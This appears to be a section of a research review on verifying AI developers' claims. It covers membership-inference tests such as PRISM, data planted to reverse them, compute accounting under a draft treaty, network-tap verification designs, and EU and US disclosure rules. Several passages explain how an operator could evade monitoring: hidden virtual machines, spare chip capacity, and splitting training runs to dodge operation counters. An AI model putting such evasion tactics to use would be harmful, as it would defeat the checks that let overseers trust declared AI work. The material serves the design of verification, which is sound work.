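Even small differences in the comparison texts can change a test's result. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) used the same model and the same set of famous sentences with two sets of non-members. The AUC was 0.83 when the non-members were the same kind of sentence with a word changed, and 0.94 when they were newly written prose in a different style.

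### Where the tests stand in 2026

Researchers now build fairer benchmarks from models whose training data is public. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses text from just before and just after a checkpoint in a model's training. Both sets of text come from the same distribution, but the checkpoint was trained only on the first.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2, an open family of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It compared texts from the training data with texts outside it, matched on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best tests, including the zlib score, one of the oldest and simplest, reached an average AUC of 0.68. Results depended heavily on the type of text. The more effective tests averaged 0.88 on a set of school maths problems but 0.50, no better than chance, on academic papers.

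In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. They arranged documents of their own in 7,814 pairs, matched on source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair by coin flip. They then repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents inserted. The original model, which had otherwise seen the same data in the same order, served as the reference.

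Documents that were new to the model and inserted once gained more than their partners in 85% of pairs, so a single exposure has a measurable effect. But the gain varied so much between documents that it seldom showed whether a particular one had been inserted. The main test detected only 3.8% of members when its threshold was set to flag 1% of non-members. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and separate thresholds for each type of document raised it to 31.4%.

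Repetition makes detection easier. For arXiv papers, the share detected rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. Nik Khah found that single sentences of 10 to 16 words were much harder to detect, since there is less text to measure. A loss test worked no better on sentences that appeared hundreds of times in the training data than on those appearing fewer than ten times. It worked well only on famous lines, which typically appeared more than a thousand times.

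### Why finding nothing proves little

A test's power is the chance that it detects an effect when there is one. If the power is low, a negative result is likely whether or not the developer used the data, so it is almost no evidence either way.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer trained on a certain document. She runs the main test from Banaei and colleagues, which flags 3.8% of documents that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. The test does not flag her document. This would happen 96.2% of the time if the developer had trained on it and 99% of the time if not, so the result lowers her estimate only from 50% to 0.962 / (0.962 + 0.99), or about 49%.

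Pooling many documents can make a test much more powerful. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect use 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test | Finds nothing if the data was used | Finds nothing if it was not | Chance of use after a negative result, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 96.2% | 99% | 49% |
| 13 matched pairs | 20% | 95% | 17% |

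The second result would be useful in a dispute, but it requires unusually good conditions. The reference model has to be almost identical to the model under test except for the disputed documents. Someone with the full training recipe and data could train a nearly equivalent one, but for most commercial models only the developer has these. An earlier published version of the same model is a weaker reference, and the test then needs 87 pairs. The auditor also needs the text in the form the developer used. When Banaei and colleagues trained on papers in one file format and tested text extracted from another, the effect was about a third as large.

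Tests on whole datasets often miss data that a model trained on, too. The best-known method, dataset inference, combines several membership scores and compares the disputed dataset with similar text that the model has not seen. When Shetty and colleagues applied it to a model they had trained on five datasets, it detected only two. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that a test of whole datasets missed nearly all the datasets the models had trained on, because the comparison text came from a different distribution.

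Badly matched comparison text can also produce false accusations. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers with posts from the website Stack Exchange. The model had seen neither, but the test wrongly flagged the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Training on other arXiv papers had made these easier to predict. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that an author could exploit this weakness by supplying mismatched comparison text. A developer that supplied the comparison text could choose passages that are easy to predict, so that the disputed ones did not stand out.

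### PRISM, a test for non-membership

In March 2026, Shetty and colleagues at JPMorgan AI Research published PRISM, a test meant to give positive evidence that a model did not train on a dataset. They knew of no earlier method for this. PRISM needs a second model but no comparison text from the same source.

The test relies on the order in which models rank documents by difficulty. Two capable models that have never seen a set of documents tend to find the same ones hard. Training on the set changes this order, because the hardest documents become easier. PRISM compares the rankings of three models:

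- The target is the model under test.
- The reference is an open model known not to have trained on the dataset.
- The distilled reference is a copy of the reference that the auditor trains on the dataset while also teaching it to imitate the target's predictions. It approximates what the target would be like if it had trained on the dataset.

To rank the documents, PRISM gives each one a Min-K%++ score. For every token in the document, the auditor calculates

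z = (log p − μ) / σ

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log-probability under the model's predictions at that point. If log p is −6, μ is −2 and σ is 2, then z is −2, so the token's log-probability was two standard deviations below the mean. The score is the average z of the K% of tokens with the lowest z. If K is 20, the score for a 200-token document is the average over the 40 tokens with the lowest z.

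The auditor ranks all the documents by this score under each model, then calculates how closely the rankings agree. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The test statistic is

Δ = ρ(reference, target) − ρ(distilled reference, target)

The target should agree more with the reference if it never saw the dataset (positive Δ), and more with the distilled reference if it trained on the dataset (negative Δ).

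A positive Δ might be an accident of which documents are in the dataset, so PRISM uses a bootstrap test. The auditor draws documents at random from the dataset, putting each one back, until she has a sample as large as the dataset. She does this 10,000 times and recalculates Δ for each sample. The p-value is roughly the share of samples in which Δ is zero or negative. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the model did not train on the dataset. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

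### Results on eight datasets

Shetty and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and eight datasets that these models had not trained on. The datasets included medical papers from PubMed, posts from Hacker News and Reddit, and emails from Enron, and each contained 359 to 990 documents. To create a model that had seen them, the team further trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 6 billion tokens, including part of each dataset.

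PRISM correctly cleared four untrained Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on all eight datasets, and every p-value was 0.0002 or lower. It did not wrongly clear the trained model on any dataset, as the p-values ranged from 0.113 to 1.0.

The team also tested the trained model on the part of each dataset held out of training. For seven datasets, PRISM correctly showed that the model had not trained on that part. The result for PubMed was inconclusive (p = 0.84). The model had trained on other PubMed papers, which may have changed how it ranked the unseen ones. An honest developer that used some material from a source might therefore be unable to show that it didn't use the rest.

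PRISM did not wrongly clear the trained model on any of the eight datasets, but on five of them Δ was slightly positive, which points towards "not trained". PRISM avoided a wrong answer on those five only because the differences were too small to be statistically significant. On arXiv papers, for example, Δ was 0.054, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.142. Four times as many documents would make that interval about half as wide. If Δ stayed the same, the interval would no longer include zero, and PRISM would clear a model that had trained on the data.

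PRISM's bootstrap measures uncertainty about the choice of documents, but not whether a positive Δ shows that the model never saw them. A p-value below 0.05 therefore does not mean that PRISM wrongly clears models that were trained on the documents less than 5% of the time. Only experiments on models with known training data can show how often this error occurs, and Shetty and colleagues tested one model that had been trained on the documents.

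### How the choice of reference model changes the answer

Shetty and colleagues repeated the test on four datasets with smaller reference models. The table gives the p-values for the model that had trained on all four, so any value below 0.05 means the test wrongly cleared the model.

| Reference model | PubMed | Hacker News | arXiv | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.858 | **0.002** | **0.030** | **0.030** |
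| Pythia, 160 million | 0.461 | **0.017** | **0.012** | **0.0004** |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.113 | 0.302 |

With either of the two smallest reference models, PRISM wrongly ruled out training on three of the four datasets. The paper explains that small models agree less well with the target, and recommends using a large enough reference model. Its conclusion that PRISM does not falsely rule out datasets used in training holds only for the larger reference models. The paper gives no rule for how large the reference model must be, so an auditor of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters could not tell whether a given reference model was large enough.

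The result also depends on how strongly the distilled reference imitates the target. The training balances imitation against learning the dataset, and Shetty and colleagues found that the weight on imitation must be above 0.6 to avoid wrongly clearing a model. They chose 0.7 after trying different weights on Wikipedia text with one model that had trained on it and one that had not. An auditor in a real dispute could not tune the weight this way without knowing whether the target had trained on the data. If the developer chose the reference model or the weight, it could try several and report only the combination that cleared it. The auditor therefore has to fix both before anyone sees a result.

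### Limits, and the untested dishonest developer

PRISM assumes that a developer used either all of a dataset or none of it, and Shetty and colleagues say that it cannot handle partial use. For example, it was not designed to judge a developer that trained on a tenth of a newspaper's archive.

The auditor also has to find a reference model that never saw the data. The usual method is to choose a model whose training data ends before the dataset's release, but this works only for recent material. Many books in a pirate library are older than any large language model, so the auditor would need an open model with searchable training data and would have to confirm that its training data does not include those books.

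The experiments used further training on an existing small model rather than training from scratch, and longer training could change the results, according to the paper. PRISM also needs the target model's probabilities for all possible tokens. Some commercial services provide these probabilities, but for others the developer would have to cooperate, and the auditor would have to confirm that she was testing the right model.

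Shetty and colleagues did not test a developer that tries to hide its use of a dataset. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) considered an accused developer that rewords copyrighted text before training on it. They found that the leading membership tests became less accurate on models fine-tuned on the reworded text, and judged such tests insufficient on their own for copyright audits. If such a developer denied training on the
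original text, whether the denial was false would depend on which meaning of "not trained on" it used. Nobody has published a test of PRISM against reworded data, but a model that had seen only a paraphrase might rank the original documents much as an untrained model would.

### Planted data can reverse a test

An outsider can also distort these tests. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) considers an honest developer that collects text from the web and an attacker who can plant text where the developer will collect it, without needing access to the developer's systems. A hostile author could plant text to make a model seem to have trained on a book it never saw, and someone else could plant text to hide real use.

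The team counted a text as used if the training data contained that text or a close neighbour, such as a passage sharing a run of seven tokens. They fine-tuned Pythia models with and without planted text and ran five membership tests. With the seven-token definition, the best test's AUC on a set of texts containing personal information fell from 0.65 to 0.09. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the test usually ranked non-members above members.

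Dataset inference failed in the same way. Its results were correct without planted text and wrong with it. With planted text, the p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.999 for data the developer had used, and fell from 0.952 to less than 0.001 for data the developer had not used.

Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that if planted text can closely imitate the effect of real members and non-members, a test that separates the two well on clean data is easier to reverse. Better tests of this kind would therefore not remove the problem. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, where a small amount of text has more influence than in full training, and did not include PRISM. A dishonest developer would be better placed than this attacker to reverse a test, because it controls all of the training data.

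### Estimating how much of a dataset was used

A developer may have used only part of a dataset, so some researchers estimate the share used instead of testing only whether any was used. An earlier method, DUCI, does this by training imitations of the model under test. For one image generator with 1.5 billion parameters, training a single imitation would take about 1,500 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

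In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) reduced the whole process to about 43 minutes. They use another generator to make altered versions of the disputed images, which serve as examples known not to be in the training data. They then treat the disputed set as a mixture of used and unused images and estimate the proportions from membership scores. In a simplified example, if used images score 10 on average, unused ones score 6 and the disputed set averages 7, then about a quarter of the set was used.

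They tested the method on five image generators with sets of 1,000 images. Even with the best of four estimation techniques for each generator, the average error ranged from about 6 to 22 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% would be compatible with no use at all. The team also left out cases where the developer had used none of the images, because existing yes-or-no tests cover that question. The results therefore do not show how often the method would report some use by an innocent developer. The results also do not show whether the method would work on language models.

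### What a test could add to a dispute

Suppose a newspaper accuses a developer of training on its entire 2025 archive, and the developer denies it. An open model whose training data ends in 2024 could serve as the reference. The auditor chooses this model, the settings and the sample of articles in advance, and the developer gives her the token probabilities she needs. If PRISM then clears the model, this is some evidence that the developer did not use the archive as a whole. The result is useful because it comes from the model, so a falsified training log would not affect it. A court could reasonably give more weight to a training record and a test that agree than to either alone.

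The result would not show that the developer left out every article or that it never trained on summaries of them, and it would not cover the developer's other models. If PRISM did not clear the model, the newspaper could not treat this as proof of use, because the PubMed result shows that PRISM can also fail to clear a model when the data was unused. If the same weights can result from training with or without an item, as the forging objection holds, then no test of the weights alone can settle whether the developer used it, however good the statistics are.

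The auditor would also have to know how often PRISM wrongly clears models like the one in dispute. That would mean running PRISM on several models of similar size that are known to have trained on comparable data. A developer could help by naming other news archives it used, so that the auditor could check whether PRISM wrongly clears its model of using those. This would be a better check than any result from a 410-million-parameter model, but the developer would have to disclose training data it may prefer to keep secret.

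## Can an auditor rule out undeclared machines and workloads?

Every method described so far examines something the operator has declared, such as a virtual machine, a log, a training run or a finished model. An operator can declare permitted work and do forbidden work elsewhere. Gloria Z describes a simple way to do this. After an auditor checks the attestation report of one confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor starts a second one on the same computer, with a different model or without the monitoring. The hardware isolates the two machines, so software in the first cannot detect what the second is doing. The operator could also use an undeclared computer.

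With enough access, an auditor can work out the most undeclared work a data centre could have done and show that it was too little to matter. She can't do this for a data centre she doesn't know about.

### What 1% of a data centre can do

Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. All the declared work follows the rules, but the operator secretly uses 1% of the capacity to train a model:

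10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations per second in total

1% of 10¹⁹ = 10¹⁷ hidden operations per second

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The hidden 1% would take a little under four months to perform 10²⁴ operations if its chips ran at full speed. Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days. At 40% of full speed, which is more typical of training, it would take about 290 days.

The figure of 10²⁴ comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans larger training runs. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number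 of training operations, which is easier to count. Because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, they chose a cautious limit that some existing models exceed. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They also expect models trained at the limit to become more capable over time as algorithms improve.

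The draft has two lower limits, which the hidden 1% would pass much sooner.

| Rule in the draft treaty | Operations | Time for the hidden 1% to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs approval and monitoring | 10²² | 28 hours |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 12 days |
| Ban on any training run | 10²⁴ | 116 days |

Groups of up to 16 H100s would need no monitoring, because they would take at least two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. The hidden 1% is 100 GPUs, more than six times as many. To be sure that hidden work stayed below 10²⁴ operations in a year, an auditor would have to account for all but 0.3% of the data centre's capacity, or all but 0.03% if it had 100,000 GPUs.

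### Adding up the declared work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, a method that would let a developer prove that it has not trained a model above a certain size. The developer gives evidence about every job in its data centres, in a form that protects its secrets. This evidence has to show that no job contributed to such a model and that the jobs' operations add up to the data centres' total capacity. In practice, some chip time will remain unverified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the operator would mainly argue that this unverified time is too little for a violation.

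Over 30 days, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours. A banned training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 278,000 GPU-hours at full speed. If the auditor confirms that 7 million GPU-hours went to permitted work, the remaining 200,000 are too few for that run. But the operator could save a partly trained model and continue the next month. Two such months leave 400,000 GPU-hours unexplained, which is enough, so the auditor has to keep a running total of unexplained GPU-hours across months.

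Confirming that a chip ran a declared job all day does not show that it did nothing else, because the chip may have had spare capacity. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they perform more operations than the job needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator could use the difference for illicit work. Chips that serve language models also have spare capacity because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

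### What each check can find

Registries and inspections are the main way to find undeclared machines. Manufacturers report the chips they make, owners report where the chips are, and inspectors visit to count them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among what inspectors could verify now or soon. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. A registry can miss smuggled chips and chips sold before it began, and it does not show what workloads a registered chip is running.

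Electricity and network meters reveal little about users' data but can expose a large undeclared load. Gloria Z notes that training a model produces different patterns of power use and network traffic than serving users does. But 100 hidden GPUs among 10,000 would add about 1% to power use, which normal variation could hide. A hidden job that replaces a declared one may not increase power use at all. An operator could also pace training so that its power use resembles that of serving users.

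Counters on the chip measure operations directly, but the operator owns the chip and may be able to falsify the readings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that ordinary accounting might miss deliberate misreporting, and proposes a security component that tracks all the inputs that could have contributed to a result. An operator could still evade this tracking by training a model with 9 × 10²³ operations, copying it out of the cluster, and bringing it back as if it were ordinary data. A second run of the same size would then take the total well above 10²⁴, while each run stayed below it. The proposed remedy is to delay data entering the cluster, possibly by months, which would be impractical for a service that answers users. Detailed counters can also leak secrets from a trusted execution environment.

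An auditor can test a chip's memory by asking for a quick calculation that uses the declared model. If the model is not in memory, the answer will arrive late. She can also fill the whole memory with random numbers and ask for the values at random positions. The operator can answer only if it kept all the numbers, which leaves no room for a hidden model. *Memory Wipes*, from the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes early trials of this on a tray of Nvidia H200 chips and reports that a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe. The test shows what was in memory at that moment, but the operator could load something else a minute later.

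An auditor can check whether declarations are true by recomputation, which means picking declared jobs at random and running them again with the same model and inputs. If an operator declares that a job took ten GPU-hours when it needed only seven, the rerun exposes three hours that the operator could have used for something else. Recomputation cannot find a job missing from the log, so the auditor must also compare the total declared chip time with the total capacity. Any missing job then leaves some chip time unexplained.

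### From "none" to "probably fewer than this many"

An auditor can't rerun everything, but a random sample can limit how much of the log is false. If a share *p* of the entries is false, and each check always exposes a false entry, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 0.1% of entries are false. The chance that one check misses them is 99.9%, and the chance that 3,000 checks all miss them is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If she finds none, she can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the entries are false.

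| Entries checked, all correct | Chance of having caught 1% false entries | Chance of having caught 0.1% | Likely limit on false entries in a log of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% | 300 |

The number of entries an auditor must check depends on the share that are false and hardly at all on the length of the log, so sampling takes little work even for a huge data centre. But sampling can't support a claim that no entries are false. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false entry among a million, the auditor would have to check 950,000.

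An operator could also hide a very large job in one false entry. The auditor can counter this by picking GPU-hours at random instead of entries, which makes a large job more likely to be checked. About 1,000 checks in a year would then give her a 95% chance of catching an operator that used false entries to hide 0.3% of the 10,000-GPU data centre's capacity, about the share needed for a banned training run. Showing that the log is complete is harder.

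### A design for rivals who do not trust each other's chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes to address this problem by recording the data that enters and leaves groups of AI servers. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, presents the design as a working draft for others to criticise. The design assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all of its country's companies, and that the verifier is a rival government that wants to steal the prover's secrets.

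The two sides could not agree on an AI chip to trust. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the proposed system, each side instead trusts its own small devices, and the two sides compare results.

The recording relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. The system would handle a user's request as follows:

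1. The request enters a group of servers over a fibre-optic cable and the reply leaves the same way. A splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to the tap. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. It has fixed circuits and no software, which leaves little to attack. The prover receives the same hashes and recalculates them to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
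3. The prover keeps the original traffic, to which the hashes commit it, and writes a list that matches the hashes to jobs.
4. Days or years afterwards, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover delivers the matching traffic to an isolated room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three sets of computers in the room, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes. They rerun the job and check that it followed the rules.
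6. If all three agree, the verifier learns the result. By default this is only that the chosen hashes raised no problem.

Rerunning the job requires fast AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. Each side therefore has its small trusted device control an ordinary AI chip. The device sends the chip the inputs but not the answer the prover claimed, so a compromised chip cannot simply repeat that answer. The device then compares the chip's answer with the claimed one.

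The taps make a hidden job's results hard to use, though they do not detect the job directly. If declared jobs explain all the traffic leaving the servers, a secretly trained model cannot leave over the network. It could still leave through radio signals, sound or the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such channels below a few thousand bits a second than to close them. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to transmit.

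This works only if reruns give exactly the same answer, without the rounding differences that Rinberg and colleagues had to tolerate. Cankaya proposes that the prover record the details that determine the order in which a chip adds numbers, such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. A computer can then reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, as Cankaya has demonstrated with a 4-billion-parameter model.

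A zero-knowledge proof could replace the isolated room. Cankaya uses figures from zkLLM, which takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, which would still allow up to 4.8 million forbidden requests a day.

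### What the design assumes

The hashes are useful only if no data can bypass the taps. Guards, cameras or sensors have to watch the building's perimeter, the taps' cables, everyone who enters, and any equipment they touch. Inspectors also have to check randomly chosen components. Cankaya doesn't expect seals or tamper-resistant chips to replace this physical monitoring in the foreseeable future.

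The design also assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, meaning one that wants to keep its cheating secret. It fails if the verifier catches it even once, so checking a small random sample could be enough to deter it.

Taps that cover only the data centre's links to the outside world should be cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) puts their initial cost at less than 0.01% of the data centre's. Traffic between the servers inside is far heavier, so taps there would probably have to record random samples. Because training can spread over a whole data centre, the verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or tap the much faster internal links.

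### What engineers have built so far

Similar equipment is already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Those devices did not have to withstand a hostile government, and nobody has published a test of Cankaya's complete system.

Some parts are in development. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running racks of H100 servers as a test site for verification methods. A government-funded team attacks these methods at the site and publishes the results, including failures.

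Related designs are also at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that would hash traffic and remove signals hidden in its timing. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a system where the verifier picks outputs at random and the prover shows that a permitted computation predicts them well. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the outputs can carry. That paper includes only a plan for a prototype.

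### Objections to the design

A reader commenting on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the version of the draft posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that exact reruns would require all software in a data centre to behave identically each time, and that the cost would drive work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already does this. The critic accepted the point but still thought training would be much harder to repeat exactly. Cankaya, who had also called training a different problem, suggested starting with checks on models in use, and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

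False alarms are a more serious problem. Some rules, such as a ban on using AI for fraud, require software to judge what a text means, and that software will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of honest jobs, checking 3,000 of them will produce about three false alarms. An operator caught cheating could claim to be another false alarm, and after enough false alarms the verifier might stop investigating. Cankaya's draft says that both sides need an agreed procedure for telling faults from cheating, but does not provide one.

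Another reader worried that the prover would have too much influence over how traffic maps to jobs and how many faults the system tolerates. Training across several data centres is also a problem because the links between them carry huge amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya suggests sampling those links at random.

A government could build a data centre the verifier doesn't know about, and this objection applies to every method here. Cankaya agreed that this is a very important problem, but treated it as outside the design's scope and thought its solutions were more political than technical. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, gives an optimistic estimate that about 0.1% of the world's computing power would escape monitoring. For every ten million H100-class chips in the world, that is 10,000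 chips. Running together at full speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours.

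## How far can regulators rely on such proofs today?

Regulators can rely on technical proof for narrow claims about declared systems, mainly when someone other than the prover controls the hardware. The law does not yet require such proof. The EU and California require AI developers to disclose information about their training data, and EU officials and US courts can demand more. These duties depend on disclosure, inspection and penalties.

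### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* describes the official template, which covers the types and amounts of data, their sources and any synthetic data. Providers give a narrative account instead of technical detail, to protect trade secrets. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that providers can disclose less about licensed data. For scraped websites, large providers have to name only the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Even an accurate summary may therefore not show whether a developer used a certain book or small website.

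According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the European Commission will not audit the training content itself, but it can act on complaints or on alerts from its panel of independent experts. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 don't need a summary of their training content until August 2, 2027.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to look beyond these summaries by demanding a provider's documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. Article 91 of the AI Act holds providers responsible for incomplete, incorrect or misleading answers, even when their lawyers supply them. Under Article 92, officials or independent experts can test a model and request its source code if the documents are insufficient or if they are investigating a systemic risk. Christoph (2026)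 writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for withholding information and for giving misleading answers, although Christoph gives a lower one for withholding information.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had not published training summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks. By late November the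 Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, and to state whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. The law does not provide for audits or set its own penalties.

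None of these rules requires an attestation report, a commitment to training records or a cryptographic proof, and neither do rules based on computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. The EU may not need a new law to accept technical proof, because Article 92 already allows access through "further appropriate technical means and tools". The Commission could specify which proofs it accepts in its detailed rules for evaluations.

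### How courts get access to training data

People who sue a developer in the United States can examine its training data much more closely than readers of a public summary can. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect training data at its San Francisco office, in a secured room on a computer without internet access. The lawyers could take notes but not copy the data.

When The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI, the company provided virtual machines for the newspapers' experts to search its training data. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the experts' programs and search results from one of these machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its file names and folder structure, so the experts had to redo work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional.

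A claimant with this kind of access can search for particular works, which a public summary rarely allows. But the developer chooses which files to present and runs the machines that hold them. Claimants can partly compensate by obtaining internal messages and questioning employees under oath, which may reveal a dataset the developer left out. Only people who sue can use these methods, and the results often stay confidential.

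### Audits that keep both sides' secrets

A developer may refuse to give an auditor its model, and an auditor may refuse to give the developer its test questions, because the developer could train the model to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both load their secrets into a TEE, which runs the test and releases only the result. The process has three steps:

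1. **Preparation.** The developer sends its encrypted model to a TEE, which can compress the model by storing its weights less precisely. The TEE attests that the compressed version came from the original.
2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation report, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that ties it to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
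3. **Use.** Another TEE serves the model to users, but only if the model's hash matches the log. Each reply carries an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

The third step supports the claims that the operator did not substitute an unaudited model and that the server kept no prompts. The second claim relies on starting every session in a new virtual machine with empty memory and no permanent storage. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident to show that the model driving the car was the one auditors had tested.

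The researchers' prototype ran a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit precision, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content.

| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU server | GPU server, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
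| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At the paper's own prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that compares the ordinary CPU server with the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to about five times, and the Blackwell tests described earlier suggest it could now be a few per cent.

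A harder problem is that everyone involved has to trust the TEE's vendor, which is Amazon for the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several vendors' hardware, so that each verifier can choose which attestation to believe. But each additional system also holds the model and the test, so a single broken TEE could leak both. The score also applies only to the test the auditor ran, so a model that produced no toxic replies to 500 prompts might still produce one to the next.

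*Cove*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, deals with audits that involve more parties or more stages. Existing designs need a custom protocol for each type of audit. Cove provides attested steps that the parties can reuse and combine without showing one another their models, code or test data. One proposed use is for two parties to verify each other's capabilities. The team published a working version for Intel TDX and demonstrated it on a confidential benchmark. A chain of these steps depends on every TEE in it, and a server's owner can forge TDX measurements. Parties that distrust one another would therefore still have to agree on who houses the machines.

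### Searching a private training set from outside

A trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, and the research group EleutherAI came closer to testing a negative claim about training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how an outside evaluator searched a private training set of more than 200,000 documents without seeing it. The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data with the same structure as the real data. EleutherAI, acting as the developer, reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents and checked the results before releasing a summary.

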